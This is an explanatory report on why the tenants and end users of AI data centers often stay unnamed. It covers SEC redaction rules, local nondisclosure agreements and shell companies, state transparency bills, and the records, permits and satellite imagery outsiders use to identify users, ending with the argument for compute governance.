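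A company that redacts a tenant's name must still believe the name is immaterial. The SEC cites the Supreme Court's test, which is whether there is a "substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important". It is hard to see how the identity of a customer responsible for most of a company's future rent could fail that test, unless shareholders need to know only the customer's credit rating. Companies often leave the parties' names in when they redact. In the SEC's *Lease Agreement*, an Ohio contract from 2024, brackets replace some details of the parties, but readers can still see that a port authority is leasing land to Erie Creek LLC. That name identifies the tenant in the lease, but few readers will know who owns the company.

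Breheny and colleagues add that a company may have to refile a contract if a redacted term becomes public, even by accident. That may be one reason landlords keep quiet when a newspaper names their tenant.

Separately, the US accounting standard ASC 280 requires a company to report when one customer provides at least 10 percent of its revenue, and the amount, but not the customer's name. The SEC used to require the name if losing that customer would seriously harm the company. In 2020 it replaced this rule with a more general requirement to describe dependence on key customers if that dependence is material. The 10 percent test is based on revenue already earned, so the Beacon Point tenant can't trigger it until the rent starts.

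These rules require a landlord to publish its tenant's name when it reports the lease under Item 1.01, or when it files the lease and cannot justify redacting the name. They do not require it to name anyone who uses the data center through that tenant. Nvidia, if it is the Beacon Point tenant, is also a listed company, but rent averaging $1.3 billion a year may be too small to be material for a company of its size.

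### Do investors need the name?

An investor can fairly object that "investment grade" gives no idea how many deals depend on the same company. Within a single landlord's business, the problem is often manageable. The Energy Mag's *Applied Digital Inks $7.5B Lease for 300 MW at Polaris Forge 3* reports that Applied Digital leased a new campus in May 2026 to the same unnamed hyperscaler as at Delta Forge 1. Shareholders can work out that one customer has 600 of the company's 1,200 megawatts. (The new lease also raises the earlier count of capacity with unnamed tenants to about 1,450 megawatts and $41.8 billion.)

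Unnamed tenants are much harder to tell apart when they rent from different landlords. Someone who owns shares in both Applied Digital and another landlord with an unnamed hyperscaler can't tell whether the two landlords depend on the same company. A fund that buys both to spread its risk may instead be increasing its exposure to one tenant.

The other worry is circular financing, in which companies fund their own customers. Suppose a chip maker leases a building and sublets it to a neocloud in which it has invested. The neocloud buys the chip maker's chips and rents them to an AI developer. Each company can report growing business, but all of it depends on the AI developer's ability to pay. If that developer cuts back, the neocloud may stop buying chips and fail to pay its rent, just as the chip maker's sales are falling. The reported chain at Beacon Point, from Nvidia to Lambda to Anthropic,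 largely fits this pattern. An investor who knew only that the tenant was rated AA- or better could not have identified that chain.

The landlord's reply is that investors don't need to see the tenant's contracts with its customers. In July Hut 8 stated that all its contracted AI capacity was "leased to or backstopped by investment-grade counterparties". The Beacon Point tenant owes the rent whether or not its own customers pay, and its credit rating already reflects the risk that it will default. Investors seem to accept this when the tenant's credit is strong, but they examine its customer contracts when its credit is weak. Carrington Brown of the investment firm Affinius Capital told Bisnow's audience that CoreWeave's own credit was below investment grade, so "people are looking at what their underlying contracts are".

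The reply is convincing for noteholders, who probably know the tenant anyway, and Moody's can lower the notes' rating if the tenant's credit weakens. It is less convincing for the December lease, because Hut 8's headline described the tenant's business instead of its credit. "A Developer of Frontier AI Models" could be as rich as Google or depend on raising new money every year.

The tenant's credit rating is less useful to shareholders than to noteholders. The Beacon Point notes mature in November 2042, about when the first 15 years of the lease should end, so the noteholders have no stake in what happens afterward. The shareholders will still own the building, and renewal would raise the total rent from $9.8 billion to $25.1 billion. The tenant's credit rating in 2026 is a poor guide to whether it will want a Texas data center in 2042.

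## What are local officials and residents told before a project is approved?

A tenant gains most from secrecy while it is negotiating for land, tax relief and power, which is also when local officials vote on the project. Some officials know about a data center a year or more before residents do, and have often agreed in writing not to mention it. In the best-documented cases, residents learned which company was behind the project only after the main votes.

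### How a project advances under a code name

A developer usually approaches a town's economic development office while still comparing sites, according to Stacie McDonald, whose firm helps developers communicate with residents. *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (Saxena, 2026) reports that developers want to keep their possible tenants, financing and engineering plans private at that stage. They therefore ask for a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) first. Officials in North Mankato, Minnesota, agreed to one by email in five minutes, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *NDAs, code names and shell companies* (2025).

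The other party to the NDA is often a shell company with little or no business of its own. In Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, a city of 16,000 people, a shell company called Balloonist LLC signed an NDA on December 1, 2023, with the Beaver Dam Area Development Corporation, a nonprofit that serves as the city's economic development arm. The agreement referred only to a "project" and barred the corporation from revealing that the project existed, according to Wisconsin Watch's *At least 4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals for billion-dollar data centers*. The company behind the project was Meta.

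The buyer also has to secure land without committing too early. It can take an option, which gives it the right but not the duty to buy at a set price, or sign a purchase contract that applies only if the project goes ahead. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025) describes conditional purchase contracts in Mason County, Kentucky, where 18 of 20 landowners agreed to sell to a company they could not identify. Timothy Grosser refused an offer of $10 million for 250 acres, 35 times what he paid in 1988. The man making the offer would not give his name. If Grosser had signed an NDA, he would have learned something about the project's purpose, timing and size, but not the company's name.

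In July 2024, Beaver Dam's council voted 12–0 for a predevelopment agreement with a second shell company, Degas LLC. In November it created a tax incremental finance district, in which a city helps pay for a development and recovers the money from the extra property tax it generates. Neither the agendas nor the minutes of these meetings mentioned a data center. A resident could have learned about it by reading the whole tax district agreement, but the agenda gave residents no reason to do so.

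The development corporation announced a "potential data center project" in February 2025, 14 months after it signed the NDA, but did not name the company. A news report identified Meta as the likely owner in April, and Meta confirmed it in December, two years after the NDA. Trent Campbell, who leads the corporation, says the city was as open as it could be and that for months nobody knew whether the project would happen. His explanation fits early 2024 better than November of that year, when the council set up a tax district for the project.

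Councils can also change zoning rules without mentioning data centers. Rosemount, Minnesota, rezoned land and approved a development plan for what officials called "Project Bigfoot". This was another Meta data center, pursued through a front company, Jimnist LLC. Menomonie, Wisconsin, signed its own NDA with Balloonist in February 2024. Two months later, its council amended an ordinance so that "warehousing" included data centers, and 15 months after that, the city announced a $1.6 billion data center proposal. The council reversed the change in January 2026, after the mayor had put the project on hold.

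Utilities need to know how much a site will consume, but their records may not name the customer. A Kentucky power cooperative's records mention a new customer near Mason County with a "2.2 gigawatt data center load" by 2031. In Georgia, reporters obtained a water authority's agreement with a data center company with even the company's name blacked out, according to WSB-TV's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledge more transparency on data center* (2026).

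An NDA can keep one local government from informing another. Pima County, Arizona, signed one with Amazon Web Services in March 2023. The agreement barred the county from revealing that the two were talking unless Amazon consented in writing or public-records law required it, according to Novaknown's *Amazon Drops Government NDAs After Keeping County Data-Center Talks Secret* (2026). Leaders of Tucson, whose utilities would have served the site, told Kainz they learned of the project late. Matt Heinz, an elected county supervisor, did not learn that the NDA covered him until a developer's spokesperson accused him of breaking it.

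### Two parishes in Louisiana

Applied Digital used nondisclosure agreements for Delta Forge 1, the campus in Rapides Parish, Louisiana, that it has leased to an unnamed hyperscaler. At least five state senators, the parish assessor and every member of the board that negotiated the deal signed them, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs*. Some date from December 2024. The board approved the project with little discussion at a public meeting on April 23, 2026, and the state announced it in May.

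Residents learned where the campus was, but not who would use it. Investors had known since April that it had a tenant, though not exactly where the campus was. At a town hall in June, officials and company representatives said an environmental study had found a negligible impact, then acknowledged that they would not release the study.

West Feliciana Parish, home of Hut 8's River Bend campus, did not use NDAs. It posted its contract with the company on the parish website, along with land appraisals and the water and power agreements. Residents still worry about noise, water and tax breaks, but they can look up what the parish agreed to.

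### What a company register shows

Anyone in Beaver Dam who looked up Balloonist LLC in a state company register would probably not have found Meta's name. These registers exist mainly so that people can deliver legal papers to a company. Many states, including Delaware, do not require a limited liability company to name its owners when it registers. When a filing does name an owner, that owner may be another shell company.

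Federal law offered residents little help, even before the government narrowed it. The Corporate Transparency Act, which took effect in 2024, required many companies to report the people who ultimately owned or controlled them to FinCEN, a bureau of the US Treasury. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, so the requirement applied only to foreign companies registered to do business there.

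The public could never search those reports, which FinCEN kept for law enforcement, other government agencies and banks. The act also exempted listed companies and their wholly owned subsidiaries from the start, so a shell company wholly owned by Meta would not have had to report. The change matters more when a private developer owns the shell company, because investigators can no longer count on having a record of its owners.

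### How common are the agreements?

In the widest but least precise survey, NBC News reviewed more than 30 data center proposals in 14 states. Kainz reports that in a majority of them, local officials had signed NDAs and worked with what appeared to be shell companies. She gives no exact count and does not explain how NBC chose the proposals. The sample may overstate how common such secrecy is, because reporters are more likely to hear about projects that residents oppose, and secrecy is one reason residents oppose them.

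The most quoted figure comes from Virginia, where the sociologist Eric Bonds and a colleague found nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) in 25 of 31 cases. Reports disagree about what the 31 cases were. Kainz calls them localities in one passage and deals in another, Michigan Public calls them projects, and Bisnow's *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret* calls them officials. A county with one secret project and ten open ones would count as one NDA case out of one in a survey of localities, but one out of eleven in a survey of projects. Bonds thinks the true figure is higher, because some governments may not treat an NDA as a public record they must disclose.

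The Minnesota Star Tribune used a clearer method. It asked every city in the state with a known data center proposal whether anyone in its government had signed an NDA, and 8 of the 12 had. Wisconsin Watch found NDAs in 4 of 7 major projects in its state. Across the three state surveys, the share with NDAs ranges from just over half to four-fifths. None of the surveys could include proposals that were still entirely secret.

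At least 50 public officials in Louisiana had signed nondisclosure agreements with the state's economic development agency since Governor Jeff Landry took office in early 2024, according to records cited by Type Investigations. The agreements cover many kinds of projects, including a steel mill and a golf tournament, so their number does not measure data center secrecy. But no elected official signed one with the agency in the previous governor's last four years, which suggests that the state had a choice about whether to use them.

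### Would projects go elsewhere?

Officials who sign NDAs mostly say companies would otherwise go elsewhere. Susan Bourgeois, who runs the Louisiana agency, says that without NDAs "our work, frankly, just doesn't happen." She also argues that NDAs let her bring more officials into the talks earlier, since a company will share more with people who have promised not to repeat it. John Estill, Mason County's attorney, would rather not be under an NDA but says signing is the only way for elected officials to stay informed.

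Applied Digital's chief executive, Wes Cummins, gives a different reason for NDAs. His company is publicly traded, and a planned campus may be important information that its shareholders do not yet have. He says an NDA protects local officials who might otherwise break insider trading rules without realizing it. That is a fair reason for officials to keep quiet until the company announces the campus. It does not obviously explain why the environmental study was still private in June, after Applied Digital had announced the lease and the state had announced the site. Cummins also said he would love to get away from NDAs because "it just feels sneaky to people".

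Several projects have gone ahead without nondisclosure agreements (NDAs). Chaska, Minnesota, refused to sign one with the developer CloudHQ, which kept talking to the city and now has preliminary approval for a data center of 1.5 million square feet. Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, says it signed none for a Microsoft complex that the company plans to expand by $13 billion. The chief executive of the developer DBT Data told an industry audience that the company won support in a community that had rejected five earlier projects, partly because those developers would not reveal the end user. This is the company's own account, so it is weaker evidence than the public record in Chaska.

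These cases show that NDAs are not always necessary, but not how many companies quietly ruled out a town because it would not sign. Secrecy can also contribute to a project's failure. The backers of a 440-acre project in Saint Charles, Missouri, withdrew after thousands of residents organized against it. The mayor, who was under an NDA, said he had pleaded with the developers for months to let him share details. Tucson's council rejected Amazon's project after a similar outcry.

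Critics also dispute that NDAs help a town compete, saying developers can use them to play towns off against each other. Pat Garofalo of the American Economic Liberties Project, a nonprofit that opposes corporate concentration, traces the practice to Amazon's 2018 contest for a second headquarters, in which every competing city and state had to sign an NDA. Annie Harala, a county board chair in Minnesota who signed one, now shares this criticism and says she would probably not sign another.

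A town that refuses to sign on its own may lose a project to a neighbor that signs, even if all the towns would get better deals by refusing together. This is an argument for a statewide rule, but a state might then worry about losing projects to neighboring states. Some Minnesota senators raised that objection in 2025, when a proposed ban failed on a 32–32 tie.

### What the 2026 bills would require

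Lawmakers in more than a dozen states have introduced bills against data center NDAs, but by August 21, 2026, only Delaware's legislature had passed a transparency measure, according to Miller (2026), in *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*. She reports significant opposition from business groups. The bills vary in whom they cover and what happens to a developer that breaks the rule:

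- The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026), probably the measure that passed, would bar state agencies, counties and municipalities from signing NDAs that restrict public information about data centers of 100 megawatts or more.
- The South Dakota Legislature's *House Bill 1246* (2026) would forbid confidentiality terms in any data center agreement with a state or local body, whatever the site's size, and make the agreements public records.
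- One version of a bill in the North Dakota Legislative Assembly would make the NDA void. It would also prevent agencies from granting permits, zoning approval or tax incentives to a developer that had signed one.
- Maryland's bill, summarized in LegiList's *SB 853* (2026), would cover economic development in general, with data centers as one example.

North Dakota's bill has the most severe penalty, because a developer could lose the project. Governor Kelly Armstrong called the bill unnecessary, according to News From The States' *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed*. He objected that, under the bill, the state-owned Bank of North Dakota could promise confidentiality to a farm seeking a loan but not to an ethanol plant. An amendment would allow NDAs for information that state law already treats as confidential.

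Elsewhere, bills to ban nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) have mostly stalled or failed. A Wisconsin Senate committee voted 4–1 for a ban in March, but the bill went no further, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 969* (2026). Wyoming lawmakers immediately rejected a broader bill, according to the Brechner Freedom of Information Project (2026). In May, Florida's governor signed a law that makes data centers pay their own utility costs but does not ban NDAs with state agencies, according to Florida Phoenix's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026). A Pennsylvania bill went to committee in the spring, and Governor Josh Shapiro has separately banned NDAs on data center projects for the agencies he oversees.

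In Beaver Dam, a nonprofit corporation signed the NDA instead of the city, an arrangement that several of these texts do not clearly address. Delaware's bill covers agencies, counties and municipalities, and a 2026 bill in the Minnesota Legislature covers elected officials and employees of a city, county or town. Neither clearly applies to a separate development corporation, unless a court treats it as part of the government.

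Banning NDAs also does not require anyone to disclose a project. In DeForest, Wisconsin, which Wisconsin Watch lists among the communities without an NDA, village staff were working with the developer QTS seven months before the public announcement. Kentucky's public-records law exempts records about a business's possible location until someone has publicly disclosed its interest. Officials used that exemption to refuse requests about Mason County from a resident and NBC News.

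A time limit on nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) addresses part of this problem. After the fight over Amazon's project, Pima County decided that every NDA would expire 90 days before a county body votes, and that the county must then disclose all details, according to the AI Now Institute. Under such a rule, Beaver Dam's residents would have heard about the data center by April 2024, ten months earlier than they did. Developers could still hold early talks in confidence. But officials who have dealt only with a shell company may not know who owns it, and so could not tell residents.

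### What the companies have promised

Microsoft gave up these NDAs before any state required it to. It announced on March 18, 2026, that it would stop using them with local governments, according to Virginia Business' *Microsoft vows to end secret data center agreements with local governments*. Microsoft's statement *Putting communities first* says the company is also finding its existing NDAs around the world and working with local governments to end them. The company will still try to keep trade secrets, such as detailed building designs and security controls, out of public records where the law allows.

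At a legislative hearing in Ohio in June, Google, Amazon and Meta declined to make the same promise and told lawmakers they still needed NDAs. Amazon changed its position on October 2, days after Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee questioned the practice. Amazon has not said whether it has released governments from NDAs they already signed. OpenAI followed in the week of the November elections, when several candidates who had promised to restrict data centers won. By November 11, Google had also announced plans to end or phase out its NDAs, according to WSB-TV.

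OpenAI has also asked lawmakers to limit developers' use of NDAs, according to the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS's *OpenAI给数据中心立规矩* (2026). Yet its own pledge may not cover many of the sites it uses, because a company that rents its data centers can keep such a pledge while its landlord continues to sign NDAs. Saxena notes that the companies' pledges do not always cover partners and contractors, and that an OpenAI project in Wisconsin still depends on two confidentiality agreements between its partners and a state agency.

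### Would naming the permit holder or tenant reveal the AI developer?

No state appears to have enacted a rule that makes a developer name the end user before a vote. When campaigners ask for one, they often mean the technology company behind the project. The American Economic Liberties Project (2025), for example, calls Google, Meta and Amazon "end users". A rule written with those companies in mind could still miss an AI developer that rents their machines. Four projects show how far different rules would reach:

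| | Beaver Dam | Delta Forge 1 | River Bend | Beacon Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company behind the project | Meta | Applied Digital | Hut 8 | Hut 8 |
| Tenant | None known | Unnamed hyperscaler | Fluidstack | Nvidia, according to news reports |
| AI developer using the machines | Presumably Meta | Unknown | Anthropic | Anthropic for about half, according to news reports |

A rule requiring disclosure of the company behind a project would identify the data center's user at Beaver Dam, where Meta is building for itself, but only if the rule covered the ultimate parent company. If it covered only the company named on the agreement, it would have revealed just the shell company, Degas LLC. At the other three sites, even a rule covering the ultimate parent would identify only the landlord, whose name was already public.

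Naming the tenant would provide new information at Delta Forge 1 and Beacon Point, but it would not identify an AI developer at Beacon Point or River Bend. Landlords might also say that they cannot comply. Bisnow reports that many data center developers have NDAs with their tenants that forbid them to name the end user, even after the project is announced. Microsoft's pledge concerns its NDAs with governments and does not release landlords from those agreements. A law could override them, but a county that only asks for the name may not get it.

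Residents may not lose much if the AI developer stays unnamed. A data center's noise, water use and load on the grid depend mainly on its size and design, and a county can demand those figures without knowing whose models run there. The name matters more to residents who object to a particular company, or who want to know whether it kept its promises elsewhere.

Timing is harder to fix because a developer may have no tenant yet when it applies for a permit, and the tenant may not have found its own customers when it signs the lease. A disclosure rule would have to apply for as long as the building operates to cover later changes. At Beacon Point, the county would also have to get Anthropic's name from Lambda, which may never have to apply to the county for anything.

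## How do outsiders find out who the tenant is?

A company that leaves its tenant's name out of an announcement still has to register subsidiaries, apply for permits and report to shareholders. Reporters, researchers and residents use those records to identify the tenant. This is easiest when a technology company builds for itself, as Meta often does, and gets harder with each landlord or compute provider between the site and the end user.

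### Company registrations and the Ohio case

In November 2025 the city commission of Piqua, Ohio, approved a $1 billion data center on about 600 acres by emergency resolution. The developer was J5 LLC, a Delaware company, and the city had signed an NDA that barred officials from naming its owner. Five months later, Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* identified the owner as Meta. The evidence fits together like this:

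1. J5 had also registered a branch in Nevada, and its annual filing there listed an address and a manager.
2. The address, 1601 Willow Road in Menlo Park, California, is a building at Meta's headquarters.
3. The manager was David Kling. In a 2021 securities filing, Facebook (now Meta) listed Kling as its deputy general counsel and secretary.
4. Pamela Gregorski, a manager at a firm that registers companies for clients, signed J5's papers in both Nevada and Ohio. Hunterbrook is therefore unlikely to have found a different company with the same name.

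The main weakness in this evidence is its age. The Nevada filing shows who controlled J5 when Kling signed on as manager, and Meta could have sold the company since. A sale seems unlikely, because a buyer could form its own shell company cheaply. Meta did not respond to Hunterbrook's request for comment.

Hunterbrook also searched OpenCorporates, a database of company registrations, for every company that listed Gregorski as an officer. It found 78, six of them linked to data centers. Meta was already the confirmed owner of four of those six, and J5 was the fifth. A shared officer is weaker evidence than the address, because registration firms work for many clients. The sixth, Hatchbo LLC, has rented 500 megawatts of power equipment from a supplier that described it as an affiliate of an investment-grade "global technology company". Hunterbrook cautioned that nothing confirms that this technology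 company is Meta.

The evidence is also circumstantial in Mount Orab, Ohio, where DB Stu LLC has proposed a data center. Gregorski incorporated DB Stu on the same day as Balloonist LLC, Meta's shell company in Beaver Dam. DB Stu's Ohio papers list an intermediary that also appears in the papers of known Meta shell companies, and its NDA is almost identical to the one from Piqua. Lawyers reuse templates, so no single clue would prove much, but together they make Meta the most likely owner. Hunterbrook found nothing as direct as J5's address.

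### Records requests and the Google case

A public-records request can produce documents that a government holds but has not published. In 2019 the Washington Post's *Google reaped millions in tax breaks* reported that an advocacy group, Partnership for Working Families, had sent such requests to the local governments that dealt with Google over its eight existing US data centers and a ninth project in Midlothian, Texas. Six replied, and their documents showed that Google had negotiated through shell companies in five of the six places.

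In Midlothian, the shell company was Sharka. It registered in Texas about four months before the city approved more than $10 million in tax breaks for it in May 2018. The city named Google as the company behind Sharka two months after the vote. Sharka changed its main address to Google's headquarters only after that, so the method used in Piqua would probably have failed before the vote.

The group started with sites it already knew were Google's and worked back to the shell companies. It could therefore show how Google had hidden its name, but it never had to identify an unknown company, as someone investigating a new project would. A records request can also fail if it comes before officials know who the company is. Google's representatives first approached Midlothian in 2016 and asked officials to sign a confidentiality agreement before naming the company. Officials learned the name about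 a year later, so the city probably had no document naming Google until then.

Even after that, other terms limited what a records request could produce. Lenoir, North Carolina, agreed to treat the data center's energy and water use as trade secrets, and Google's subsidiary then moved to exempt them from public-records law. Google told the Washington Post that competitors could use such figures to draw conclusions about its technology. In Midlothian, Google's subsidiary could decide which documents the city released, even if the state attorney general considered them public.

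### Permits, utility filings and job advertisements

Permits are better evidence of what a company is building than of who will use it. Data centers normally need an air permit because their backup diesel generators pollute. The application lists the generators and their capacity, and often includes the address, the facility's owner and blueprints. The generators' total capacity used to be a good guide to a site's peak power, but Epoch AI warns that the largest AI data centers increasingly have backup for much less than their peak power.

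Building records have a similar gap. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation has a record for a one-story, 761,000-square-foot data center in Gray County, with an estimated cost of $400 million and a completion date of November 2027. It lists the owner as IP Meitner Land LLC and indicates that the tenant is not paying for the work.

Still, a permit application can reveal a project's scale early. In Pike County, Ohio, a company applied to the state in May 2026 to build what would be one of the country's largest data center complexes, and local reporters covered the plan three weeks later (Forster 2026, *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County*).

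Utility and grid filings help locate large new loads, though a utility may leave out the customer's name, as the Kentucky power cooperative did near Mason County. The filings are more useful when combined with land records. *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, from the newsletter Measured AI, lists 801 acres of undeveloped land that Meta owns in central Ohio. One 373-acre parcel is next to the substation that the newsletter identifies as Meta's interim grid connection. The land records identify Meta as the owner, and the substation suggests what the land is for. If a shell company held the land, the substation alone would not identify Meta.

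Job advertisements can show what a company plans to do at a site. In Chillicothe, Ohio, Alignment Engine presented its first development at a former paper mill as a "data hall". J News Network's *Behind the “Data Hall”* (2026) shows from hiring records and corporate disclosures that the company planned much more than a room of servers. In that case, reporters already knew the company's name. An AI developer's advertisement for technicians in a small town would be a strong hint about the tenant, but the landlord or a contractor may do the hiring instead.

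### What satellite images can identify

Epoch AI distinguishes AI data centers from warehouses and factories in satellite images by looking for a combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and a substation. It counts the cooling units and their fans to estimate how much heat the site can remove, and from that how much power its computers can use.

Outsiders can sometimes identify the company from the building's design. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. It found large buildings and matched them to an Amazon site in Indiana. This method works because Amazon repeats its designs. It would work less well for a landlord that puts up similar buildings for several tenants. Even a perfect match to Amazon does not identify the customers who rent Amazon's chips.

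Location can also mislead outsiders about who uses a building. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes a Meta data center spread across a business park in New Albany, Ohio, partly in weatherproof tents and partly in buildings owned by the landlords QTS and Vantage. While looking for parts of it, Epoch AI found Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same area, so not every new building there is Meta's.

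Infrared video from drones can show whether a data center's machines are running, but not whose work they are doing. On August 31, 2026, the roof vents on four of six Meta tents (67 percent) were hot, and turbines with about 69 percent of the neighboring gas plant's capacity were operating. The two figures agree closely, and Epoch AI counted those four tents as operational.

### Public databases

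Epoch AI combines these methods in a database of 96 sites. It puts their IT capacity at 15.1 gigawatts, or 19.6 gigawatts including cooling and other overhead. It estimates that the database covered 46 percent of the world's working AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent, so more than half is probably at unlisted sites. Most entries are in the United States, and Epoch AI mainly includes sites that opened in 2024 or later or are under construction. It acknowledges that many sites below 100 megawatts could together make up a significant share of capacity.

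When Epoch AI infers a site's chips from their owner and the opening date, it uses a separate dataset of which companies own which chips. For example, it assumes that a Google site that opened in early 2026 has a mix of two generations of Google's own chips. If Epoch AI has identified the wrong owner, its estimate of the site's computing power may also be wrong.

Epoch AI's summary lists a chip owner for four of the five largest sites by power: Amazon at New Carlisle, Indiana; SpaceXAI at Colossus 2 in Memphis; Oracle at Abilene; and Microsoft in Atlanta. It lists none for the fifth, a 473-megawatt site in Malaysia called DayOne Nusajaya, presumably after its landlord.

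Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 500 megawatts, the true value would then usually be between about 360 and 700 megawatts. Its cooling model gave estimates between 77 and 118 percent of the other figures available for comparison. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same figures.

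Other databases do not always identify the tenant. The research firm SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images, but it sells its results to companies instead of publishing them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI disagree about how fast sites are growing. *Data Centers 2026*, by Data Center Richness, notes that Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to be the first site to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. Two broader project databases, Cleanview and Data Center Map, list J5 LLC as the developer in Piqua, so a search for Meta may not turn up the project.

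### Working back from the AI developer

Securities filings can identify who uses a data center. SpaceX, which now owns the developer of the Grok models, trains its own AI and also rents out chips. In a passage from its May 2026 prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), SpaceX said that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II and that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity across Colossus and Colossus II. Few public documents connect a named AI developer to named sites so directly, though SpaceX did not say in the passage how much of each site Anthropic would use.

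Anthropic later expanded the arrangement to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, but it may not last that long. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial commitments end in January and March 2027.

Other suppliers' filings also identified Anthropic as a customer before it published its own prospectus. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found a July filing in which the landlord TeraWulf disclosed a 20-year lease for about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus. Anthropic's largest deals, with Google and Amazon, appeared only as part of larger totals.

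Anthropic disclosed much of this in the prospectus it filed in October. By the November 10 amendment, its purchase and lease obligations came to $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), well above the totals reported from the first version. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum payments Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity.

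Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared the amended prospectus with what Anthropic's partners had filed during the year. It counted 18 relationships, including investments as well as supply contracts, and found that both sides named each other in only four. Eight appeared by name only in Anthropic's prospectus, four only in the partner's filings, and two in neither. For five of the suppliers, the comparison looks like this:

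| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Yearly value as a share of the supplier's revenue | How the supplier refers to Anthropic in its 2026 filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | About 4% | "a private company" |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | 1.5% | By name |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2.1% | Not by name |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 63% | By name in its prospectus, "Customer B" in a quarterly report |
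| Akamai | About $11.6 billion | 39% | By name, though Anthropic's prospectus omits Akamai |

Suppliers mostly named Anthropic when the contract was large compared with their own business. Akamai, a much smaller cloud company than Google, had to treat an $11.6 billion customer as important, while Google's parent could leave out the name of a customer that had promised ten times as much. The sample is small and Amazon is an exception, but if the pattern holds, the biggest cloud companies are the least likely to name their customers.

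Even a complete list of suppliers would not identify the sites, and some useful figures are missing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Anthropic redacted prices per group of chips and the capacity milestones tied to Amazon's financing, under the same rule that landlords use. Anthropic's prospectus names Fluidstack as a provider of data center services, but Global Data Center Hub also describes a guarantee of up to $500 million for an unnamed US colocation provider's power contract.

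When no document names the tenant, reporters rely on unnamed sources, as they did with Nvidia at Beacon Point. Readers cannot check what these sources say, and a source who knows about one contract may not know about the next one in the chain. Later documents do not always show whether a report was right. One press report put Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud at $200 billion over five years, but the first version of the prospectus later gave a minimum of about $114.5 billion over seven. Zinner could not tell whether the report was wrong or had counted different agreements.

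### Delays and mistakes

Like Beaver Dam, other communities learned the tenant's name late. *Meta Unveils $800M Data Center in Ohio* (Raffetto, 2025) reports that construction in Middleton Township, Ohio, began in the fall of 2023, but local development groups did not name Meta until April 2025. In Piqua, outsiders identified Meta much faster, but still five months after the city approved the project and its tax relief.

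Epoch AI has reported that it first estimated the capacity of a Microsoft building in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts because its analysts mistook a type of outdoor air-cooled condenser for evaporative cooling towers. They caught the mistake because the figure was unrealistic for the building's size. A misidentified tenant would be harder to catch, since one technology company is usually about as plausible as another. Companies that refuse to confirm a correct name also tend not to deny a wrong one, so mistaken attributions may go uncorrected for a long time.

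### Customers inside a shared cloud

All of these methods rely on evidence outside the cloud company's own records, such as a building, a permit or a contract large enough to report. A customer that rents part of a running data center may leave no such evidence. At the Abilene site's ratio of computing power to electricity, 10,000 H100-equivalents would use about 8 megawatts, or 1 percent of the site's IT capacity. Epoch AI's margin of error for a site that size is hundreds of megawatts. But those chips, running for 100 days at 40 percent of their peak, would perform about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for a substantial training run.

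Outsiders can also struggle to tell which data centers a large customer uses. Anthropic has software that distributes its work among four families of chips at different cloud companies, according to Forlini. The software can move a job from one provider to another without a new lease or construction. Satellite images are less helpful for Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside.

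Anthropic's plan to lease more chips directly and run them in dedicated facilities could make some of its computing easier to trace. It would not help outsiders trace smaller developers, or foreign companies that rent a few thousand chips through a subsidiary. The cloud company's account and billing records would show who those customers say they are, but outsiders can't see those records.

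## Why would anyone need to know who uses the computing capacity?

Cloud companies' account records could supply much of the information missing from permits and satellite images, but collecting them is worthwhile only if somebody can use that information. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the best-known case for collecting them. Its argument starts with the huge amount of computing that the most capable models need. The amount used to train notable AI systems had doubled about every six months and grown 350-million-fold in 13 years.

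Data, algorithms and finished models are hard to control because anyone who obtains them can easily copy them. Computing power, however, comes from physical machines. Sastry and colleagues argue that it is a practical point of oversight because it can be detected and measured, people can be denied access to it, and few firms supply it.

### The four premises in the market of 2026

Computing power is detectable because training a large model takes thousands of chips, a big building and a lot of electricity. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues described AI supercomputers that drew up to dozens of megawatts. By November 2026 the largest site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 megawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The biggest sites have therefore become easier to find. But Sastry and colleagues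 acknowledged that finding a data center does not identify the models inside it, and that identifying them would require the owner to monitor and report on its customers.

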